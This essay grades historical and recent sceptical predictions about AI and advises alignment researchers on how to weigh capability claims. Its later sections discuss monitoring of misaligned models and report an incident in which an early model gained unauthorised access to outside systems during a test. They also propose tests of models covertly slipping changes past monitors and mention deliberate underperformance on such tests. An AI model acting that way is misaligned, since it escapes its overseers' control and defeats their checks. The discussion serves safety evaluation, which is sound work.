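Pretraining did not stop improving either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The figures give each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is strong evidence against a permanent wall in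 pretraining, although it comes from one company and one kind of text. The evidence is also compatible with a shortage of text in 2024 that researchers have since found ways around.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 caused the next round of doubt. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. The worry now was that neither larger models nor more reinforcement learning would bring big gains. Greenblatt had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then, and he noted that much larger models and much more reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. But he estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate.

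People had largely compared GPT-5 with their expectations of it, or with the model just before it. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. GPT-5's was only about one and a half times as long, but o3 was less than four months old. One commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The commenter was right, as the best model at the end of December had a horizon of about five hours. Eleven months later the figure was 27 hours, about twelve times GPT-5's. The commenter had good reason to reject a very steep forecast for 2025, but GPT-5 was not a sign that progress was about to stall.

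### When a new method takes over

Sceptics sometimes say that reasoning models prove them right, because developers would not have needed a new method if the old one had been enough. Optimists answer that the sceptics predicted a stall and there wasn't one. The success of reinforcement learning doesn't refute the 2024 prediction that pretraining on human text would bring smaller and smaller gains, because that prediction was about one method. Anyone who went on to conclude that AI would stop improving was making a false claim about capabilities.

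Marcus's case is less clear because he described the method in two ways. He first said that deep learning was hitting a wall, and reinforcement learning on a language model is still deep learning, so it can't be used to defend that claim. He later described the method as "pure scaling", which he defined as adding more data and computation to existing kinds of language model. Reasoning models use the same kind of network but a different kind of training, so it isn't obvious whether they count as pure scaling. The success of o1 would be a fair test only if he had settled this before it came out.

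Optimists who predicted that capabilities would keep growing were right, but those who predicted that larger pretraining runs would be enough can't count reasoning models as a success. A long exponential trend may consist of several S-curves, with each new method taking over as the last one levels off. In that case, continued growth depends on how quickly researchers find new methods. They have found them several times, which is some evidence that they will again, but it doesn't show that the next one will arrive in time to sustain the trend.

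Tasks with checkable answers could be the next input to run short, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. METR's finding that none of the models' tests were useful fits this prediction. The recent speed-up in pretraining is a reason not to rely on this prediction, because learning to predict text doesn't require anyone to check an answer.

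## Which objections predicted what happened

After GPT-4 came out, Marcus gave a narrower account of his 2022 essay than its title had suggested, and Minsky denied making the forecast that *Life* printed. To find out how well an objection predicted the future, one therefore has to go back to the original text. A fair score takes four steps:

1. *Fix the claim as its author first wrote it.* Later clarifications don't count.
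2. *Extract a prediction with a date or a test.* If the author gave none, use only what the original text supports.
3. *Judge the outcome and date the verdict.* Something that machines couldn't do in 2014 may be routine in 2026.
4. *Check the reason.* People who forecast rain because their knees ache are sometimes right about the rain.

Armstrong and colleagues care about the first step because of hindsight bias. People come to believe that events could not have gone differently and unconsciously edit their memories until they recall having been right. The remedy is to ignore what happened later and ask what a sensible reader should have believed at the time.

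Choosing only famous cases also distorts the score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The four misses were all too optimistic, but cautious forecasts rarely get much attention, so this sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu avoided choosing the cases by using Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Nobody has a similar list of objections to AI, and people tend to remember the ones that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

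### The 2014 verdicts, twelve years later

Dreyfus's 1965 paper impressed Armstrong and colleagues. Dreyfus had noticed a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that it would continue. He was also right that programs would struggle with ambiguity, and right about why. In their view, he made his predictions too extreme, especially when he suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. By 2014, digital computers could beat any human at chess and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay.

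Dreyfus thought ambiguity would stop digital computers, but they now handle it well, so he looks worse on that point than he did in 2014. A 2014 assessment praised him for seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off. That was too generous even then, because MacHack was playing at club level two years after his 1965 paper.

They extracted three predictions from Searle's 1980 paper. Besides the failure of symbolic AI, these were:

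- Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does, if everything else is equal.

They judged both that prediction and the one about philosophical progress correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI. But that move is hardly evidence of philosophical progress, since the people who built language models relied on more data, more computation and better training, and didn't need a new theory of meaning. The prediction about philosophy is also worded so weakly ("may help") that almost nothing could refute it.

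In 2014 it was too early to judge the prediction that brain-like components would give an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues imagined two teams trying to pass the Turing test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building with brain-like parts. GPT-4.5 has since passed a version of the test on ordinary digital chips. It is a neural network, a design loosely modelled on the brain, but Searle denied that simulating nerve cells was enough, so its success counts as a win for the first team. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because investors put far more money into digital computers than into anything Searle would have accepted, but the evidence so far is against the prediction.

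One prediction drawn from Lucas's argument was that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI. Gödel sentences have not been a noticeable source of the many problems engineers have had with language models.

The optimist in their study was Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. They divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, allowing two extra years for each to come true. In 531 assessments, the volunteers judged the statement true 27 per cent of the time, weakly true 15 per cent, weakly false 14 per cent and false 32 per cent, and couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil was therefore judged at least weakly right in 42 per cent of assessments, or 48 per cent without the unclassifiable ones. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific.

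Kurzweil's own reviews gave him 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent. The difference is a good reason not to let forecasters, including sceptics, mark their own work. In *A brief update*, Marcus wrote that events had confirmed his December 2022 predictions of mass-produced misinformation and of deaths linked to chatbots. The prediction about deaths was specific enough for others to check, but whoever scores the one about misinformation largely decides how much is enough to confirm it.

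Assessments of the Dartmouth proposal have changed the most. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of the tasks it listed. Machines now use language and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. The proposal underestimated the time needed by about seventy years, but its goals were achievable.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied about as widely among experts as among non-experts. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and forecasts that had already failed followed the same pattern.

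If Chen and colleagues are correct that AI had reached human level by early 2026, the people who predicted in 2006 that it would take about twenty years got the date right. But people had been predicting "in about twenty years" for decades, often for much the same reasons, so the success of the 2006 forecasters wouldn't show that they knew anything the others didn't.

Experts tend to be reliable when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are in that position, but nobody who predicted human-level AI had ever seen it arrive. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished problems that can be solved by steady work from those that need a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve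 years later.

### Tournaments and surveys

Recent studies ask a fixed group of people the same questions in advance, which largely avoids the problem of famous cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI:

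- *Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.* Superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6.
- *Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three tests for language models.* Superforecasters gave the scores that models reached probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Experts gave them 21.4, 25 and 43.5.

One surprise proves little, since an event given a 2.3 per cent chance should still happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise every score at once. It is therefore fairer to say that each group made a single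 large mistake about the pace of AI, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

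Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked 339 experts a somewhat easier question, since substantial help from AI would count, and the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey.

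A few people had expected this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, credits the former Google chief Eric Schmidt with predicting it in July 2025, and notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Others were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast giving an OpenAI model a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2025.

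Forecasts made only a year ahead have been much more accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40 per cent on the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the best model scored 40.7, and 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research, where the best score was 1.13. Forecasts were too high on a programming test (88 against 80.9 per cent) and too low on a test of computer use (60 against 72.6). The only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and the best model scored 82. Most participants found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI forecasting, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey therefore shows that enthusiasts can forecast a year ahead, but not that sceptics would have done worse. Participants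 who expected machines to take longer to outperform people did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He underestimated progress in his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he expected models to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

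*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 it evaluated overestimated progress, which seems to contradict Todd. But it collects notable public statements, and it points out that people who make such statements about the near future tend to expect a lot of progress. Todd relied largely on panels whose members had to answer even if they had nothing exciting to say. So progress can be slower than the boldest public forecasts and still faster than most people expect.

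### Litt, Zitron and Musk

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, that by 2030 no AI would be able to independently write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and get $250 if he won, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25 per cent. He conceded in August 2026, soon after OpenAI announced new results on ten open questions. *Annals* had not accepted a paper by an AI, but he expected that to happen soon.

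In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt says that models in 2025 knew almost everything but seemed to lack some of the abilities that mathematicians use. Some of these abilities were easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because models could compensate with what they did better than people. He had assumed, as Dreyfus did, that a machine would need the same abilities as people. He adds that models are still good at only a small part of what mathematicians do. His sceptical claim is easy to score because the bet had a date, a standard and money at stake.

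Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and has a popular podcast and newsletter attacking the AI industry, has a much worse record. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks his claims against later events. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Tsai (2026) quotes more of Luu's list in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*. Zitron thought that the coding tool Cursor could not plausibly sell for $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He expected the AI bubble to burst by June 2026, and it didn't. In January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier, although the longest time horizon had grown about fivefold since March 2025.

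Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* notes that Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most later ones were untestable or not yet due. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks Zitron is right about the larger risks: cheap open models will take business from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies' revenue is unlikely to cover their commitments. That may yet happen. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited sceptic Luu had seen, so the audit shows that people should stop relying on Zitron, but not that sceptics in general do badly.

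Elon Musk has made the opposite mistake of predicting advances too early. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. An investor offered to raise Marcus's bet against this to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". At the end of August 2026, according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The three claims differ slightly in wording, but the predicted date became a year later each time.

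Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, Musk's first predicted date could slip from 20 months away to five years away, in April 2029, and still fit the rule, so the rule is not much help to anyone planning around these forecasts.

### Marcus's ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if he loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. An early forecast in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles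 Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83 per cent.

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he was right. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Under the terms of the bet, a task counts if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has bothered to try it. By that standard, the tasks looked like this in December 2026:

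1. *Follow a new film and know when to laugh.* Unclear without a test on films that models have never met.
2. *Read a new novel and answer questions about it.* Probably feasible. *2025 in AI predictions* thought that AI could perhaps do this a year ago.
3. *Write obituaries of* New York Times *quality without inventing anything.* Unclear. Models still invent facts, but a system can check its draft against sources.
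4. *Learn almost any new video game within hours.* Not yet. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a Claude model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but that agents were far below top players at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game that models struggled to get better at through practice.
5. *Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.* Unclear, though a program can look up every case it cites.
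6. *Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.* Unclear. Models often finish a day's programming, but few human programmers could meet this standard either.
7. *Write Pulitzer-calibre books.* No. Planned Obsolescence still called agents' writing poor in August.
8. *Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.* No, for the same reason.
9. *Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.* Arguable since the autumn. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much help Alpöge gave Claude.
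10. *Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check.* Probably feasible. The agreed test is 20 papers out of 20, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to millions of lines of this kind.

On the terms that Marcus agreed to, two tasks is a better estimate than "approximately zero", with a third arguable and four unclear. "Approximately zero" is defensible if a task counts only after a model has passed a formal test of it. Marcus is still well placed to win, because Brundage can lose only two tasks. If models can't write great books and screenplays by the end of next year, they will have to do all the other tasks, including the video games, for Brundage to win.

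### Scores for the main objections

An asterisk marks an extracted prediction.

| Objection | Kind of claim | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1840s: machines originate nothing | Capability, all machines | No machine will find what its makers don't know how to find* | Wrong |
| "Machines will never do X", before 1950 | Capability, all machines | No machine will learn from experience | Wrong |
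| Bar-Hillel, 1960: the box in the pen | Capability, all machines | No program will choose the right meaning | Wrong |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: translation needs learning | Method | Programs that can't learn won't translate consistently well | Right |
| Lucas, 1961: Gödel's theorem | Minds are not machines | Self-reference will hold back advanced AI* | No sign of it |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers | Capability, all digital machines | They will fail at ordinary translation | Wrong |
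| Dreyfus, 1965: rules of thumb | Method | Programs that use them will stall on informal tasks | Right |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Method | Networks with more layers will be "sterile" | Wrong |
| Lighthill, 1973: combinatorial explosion | Method | Search with hand-written knowledge won't give general intelligence | Right |
| Hofstadter, 1979: chess | Method | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong |
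| Searle, 1980: the Chinese room | Inner property | None about performance | Not testable this way |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Method | Standard networks won't reliably recombine familiar parts* | Wrong for later networks |
| Marcus, 2001: explicit symbols | Method | Networks won't reason well without symbolic tools* | Wrong in Olympiad mathematics |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: the octopus | Method and inner property | Models trained on text can't advise on unfamiliar emergencies* | Wrong on advice, open on meaning |
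| LeCun, 2022: the object on the table | Method | Text won't teach a model that the object moves too | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022: the wall | Method | Deep learning is about to stall* | Wrong |
| Kalai and Vempala, 2023: hallucination | Method | Calibrated predictors of text will state some falsehoods | Right so far |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024 | Method | Irrelevant clauses will go on misleading models* | Partly right, with a smaller effect |
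| The limits of pretraining, 2024 | Method | Pretraining on human text will bring smaller gains | Possibly right at first, wrong by 2026 |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Method | Systems built in coming decades won't closely resemble human minds | Open |

### Claims about methods and claims about all machines

The four capability claims about all machines were wrong. Of the 14 method claims, four were right, seven were wrong, two had mixed results and one is still open. Method claims did better, but a claim about all digital computers also covers every method that runs on them, so it can't be more probable than the same claim about any one method. Someone who makes the narrower claim will be right more often, even if they know no more about machines.

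The subject of the claim seems to matter more. Three of the four correct method claims concerned programs that relied on hand-written rules or couldn't learn, while six of the seven wrong ones concerned neural networks. Bar-Hillel and Lighthill argued that the work required grows with the size of the problem, which more money and faster computers could not change. The argument about hallucination is similar, since a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Most critics of neural networks pointed to something the networks of their day lacked, and later networks often gained it or worked without it.

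This rule has at least one exception, the 2024 argument about pretraining, which also named a specific obstacle but held for a year or so at most. Twenty famous objections are also a small sample, and several could be classified differently. For example, Bar-Hillel's remark about the pen would have been a fairly good claim about a method if it had been about programs with typed-in facts. He wrote "existing or imaginable", so it counts as a bad claim about all machines.

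### Forecasts about the economy

Some people think that sceptics have been wrong about what AI can do but right about its economic effects. So far, the sceptics have been largely right about output and employment. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects on either by now, and that there haven't been any. Three of the optimistic predictions that AI Forecast Ledger lists as wrong were also about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by late 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

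But it is safe to forecast that a large economy will change little in two years. In the 2022 tournament, predicting no change was hard to beat. Sceptics deserve more credit if they also explained why capable machines would have little effect at first, for instance by pointing out that radiologists do much more than read scans.

Forecasts of the AI industry's revenue, by contrast, were too low. Participants in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. That forecast was proportionally further off than any of the survey's forecasts of test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

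Sceptical forecasts of a crash have also failed so far. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), made such a forecast testable. Remmelt put the chance of a crash by the end of 2026 at about one in four, and one of the conditions was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in a quarter. With less than a month left, there is no sign of anything like that.

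So forecasts about the economy have not been more accurate in general. Sceptics did well on jobs and output but badly on revenue. Planned Obsolescence made ten forecasts in January 2026 and scored them in August, and the results suggest why AI can do so much in mathematics and still change so little elsewhere. Models far exceeded the forecasts in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and no agent was close to being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Much paid work, like planning these events, involves chasing replies, changing plans and judging what people want.

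## How alignment researchers can weigh current sceptical claims

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to limit the damage when they don't. Much of this work relies on claims about what models can't do yet. For example, if no current model could copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there, a company might put off building defences against that. Being wrong about a model's abilities can therefore do more harm in safety work than in a debate about computer chess, because a safety team may leave out a safeguard it needed.

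### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the chance that *misaligned* models, ones with aims their developers didn't intend, would contribute to a catastrophe. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, agreed that the risk from July's models was probably low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made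 them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

So the reassurance depends on a capability claim, and such claims go out of date. The risk report covers models up to 15 July, and the review appeared 14 weeks later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled in those 14 weeks. The models in the report stayed the same, but a company may be tempted to reuse the claim for their successors. Even an unchanged model can turn out to be more capable than its tests showed. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC, a reasoning test, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the software around it stopped discarding its private reasoning after every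 action.

Earlier reviews show how the grounds for such a claim can weaken. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this happened during a security test that should have had no internet connection, and that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The incident was not a catastrophe and did not involve the public version, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement. But it shows that how much reassurance researchers can take from a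 lack of known incidents depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for them.

By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they had posed a low risk of catastrophe.

A claim that models are not capable enough to be dangerous should therefore expire, for example after three months or when the next model arrives, whichever comes first. It also needs a test that would overturn it sooner. Current models must fail that test, because a test on which they already get top marks can't show when the next model becomes more dangerous. According to the commentary on the risk report, models were already getting top marks on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

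To test the claim about sabotage, staff could ask a model to hide a harmless change in the company's code while the usual monitoring runs. They could decide beforehand to withdraw the claim if the change escapes notice more than once in a hundred attempts. A low escape rate would not be conclusive, because a model that recognised the exercise might fail on purpose. Anthropic itself says that models may be better at covert action than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

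In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies don't make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra also thinks it is hard to set confident limits on risk, even for the next few months. That difficulty is a reason to keep expiry dates short. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checking one model when it goes on sale. Such assessments can also cover models that only the company's staff use.

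### Five questions for a sceptical claim

An alignment researcher who hears that AI can't do something, or won't do it soon, could ask:

1. *What kind of claim is it?* A capability claim can help decide which safeguards are necessary. A method claim can do so only if nobody is using another method, and an inner-property claim doesn't say what the machine will do.
2. *Which premise carries it?* Anthropic's case relies heavily on the premise that models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from the people overseeing them. If that is false, a clean test record is much weaker evidence.
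3. *What does it forbid, and by when?* "AI won't transform research any time soon" forbids nothing until someone says what would count as transforming it and gives a date.
4. *How have the speaker's similar claims turned out?* Being right about the price of a company's shares is not much evidence of being right about what its models can do.
5. *What changes if the claim is wrong?* Sometimes a team wastes a week, and sometimes it gives a dangerous model access to its own training code.

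A team can think a sceptic is probably right about what a model can't do and still take precautions. Suppose the chance that the model can do something harmful is 20 per cent, and that it would do it if it could, but a safeguard would certainly prevent it. On average, the safeguard is worth having if the harm would be more than five times as great as the burden of the safeguard.

### What a critic's "no" is worth

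Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that models will or won't reach some milestone by a certain date, and then a critic says that they won't. How much this should change the researcher's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the critic's "no" is if the models will fail than if they will succeed:

odds of failure afterwards = odds of failure before × likelihood ratio

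The rates for these two critics are invented:

| | Habitual pessimist | Discriminating critic |
|---|---|---|
| Says "no" to milestones that models miss | 95% | 80% |
| Says "no" to milestones that models reach | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 95/80 ≈ 1.19 | 80/20 = 4 |
| Chance of failure after a "no", starting from 50% | 54% | 80% |

The pessimist's "no" is weak evidence, because the pessimist would probably have said it whatever models could do. The pessimist can still easily have the better overall record. If models miss 180 out of 200 milestones, for example, the pessimist might be right about 175 and the discriminating critic about 160. Researchers should therefore score predictions about the milestones that models reached separately from predictions about those they missed.

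However, the researcher should take notice when the pessimist says "yes". The pessimist says "yes" to 20 per cent of the milestones that models reach and only 5 per cent of those they miss, so a "yes" raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. By the same calculation, an optimist who predicts success for 95 per cent of the milestones that models reach and 80 per cent of those they miss provides as little information as the pessimist.

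Several critics can be more informative than one. If five pessimists say "no" for independent reasons, the chance of failure rises to about 70 per cent, but it stays near 54 per cent if they all repeat one argument.

Few real critics have made enough dated predictions for anyone to estimate these rates well. A record on short-term questions may also be a poor guide to long-term ones. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions settled by 2025 and their views on the risk of human extinction. Combining forecasts helped much more than picking the best group. Taking the median improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

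A track record is most useful to someone who can't assess the argument. Anyone who can check a critic's premises should do that first, and be careful not to count the same evidence twice.

### Motives and credentials

People often dismiss a claim about AI because of who is making it. They say that company leaders are selling something and that sceptics are enjoying the attention. Both charges can be true, since leaders of AI companies benefit when investors expect a lot from their models, and critics sell books and newsletters.

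A motive makes someone more likely to say a thing whether or not it is true. If a company would call its models safe in 95 per cent of the cases where they are safe and in 80 per cent of those where they aren't, its statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.19. The motive has removed most of the statement's value as evidence, but the statement would be evidence of danger only if the company were more likely to call its models safe when they are unsafe than when they are safe.

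The history of forecasts is a reason not to go further. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many people accused him of falling for company leaders' hype. His forecasts turned out to be mostly too cautious, and even the leaders' were only slightly too optimistic.

A company may also want customers to think its models are extremely capable and regulators to think they are not capable enough to be dangerous. Anyone who discounts the first claim because of commercial interest should discount the second too.

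A claimant's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim themselves. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't matter for judging whether the proof is correct, because anyone can run the proof checkers. Safety assessments are harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

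*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are good reasons to want other evaluators and to publish more of the evidence, but weaker reasons to think METR's conclusions are false, especially when it criticises Anthropic, because its ties would make such criticism less likely.

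A charge of bad motives can also become impossible to refute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists things the company did for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting a California law on AI. Mowshowitz notes in summarising the reply that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. But if critics treat selling a product as evidence of greed and delaying one as clever marketing, nothing the company does could count against the charge.

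A sceptic's credentials are only a partial guide to whether a claim is right. Dreyfus, an outsider, was right that the experts were too optimistic but wrong about what digital computers could do, so it would have been a mistake either to trust him completely or to ignore him. Credentials are evidence that someone knows the relevant facts. They are more useful for judging claims about how a network works than predictions of when machines will reach some milestone, which experts have often got wrong.

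### Sceptics about speed and scale

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a position he calls *responsible AI scepticism*. Responsible sceptics doubt three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly lead to systems far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. They accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't call models parrots or claim that deep learning is about to hit a wall. But they expect slower self-improvement, more uneven abilities and a more gradual transformation.

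One of their reasons is that changes this large are extremely rare, so only very strong evidence could show that one is about to happen. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves open how strong the existing evidence is. Someone who starts at 1 per cent and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claims are true as if they are false should move to about 17 per cent. Supporters of the three claims can point to such evidence. Williams cites METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

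Claims that progress will be "slower" or "more gradual" also rule out very little without numbers. Todd estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed 30 months after its publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. A delay of that size would give alignment researchers a few extra months, whereas a delay of 30 years would give them most of a career. A sceptic could make the disagreement testable by predicting, for example, that at the end of 2028 no AI company will be able to leave a month of its research entirely to models.

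Williams doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, and concludes that the possibility that the three claims are true should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also thinks the best of these arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Alignment researchers can accept much of this scepticism and still work on much the same problems, though they might prioritise them differently.

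### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that by "normal" they meant AI resembled general-purpose technologies such as electricity, cars and the internet, not that it was boring or unimportant. A summary of the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives their forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years.

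This forecast relies on the time it takes to reorganise work around a new technology. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate new methods and capabilities from products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a capability, a code editor with AI built in is a product, and people writing simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Each stage takes time, and testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

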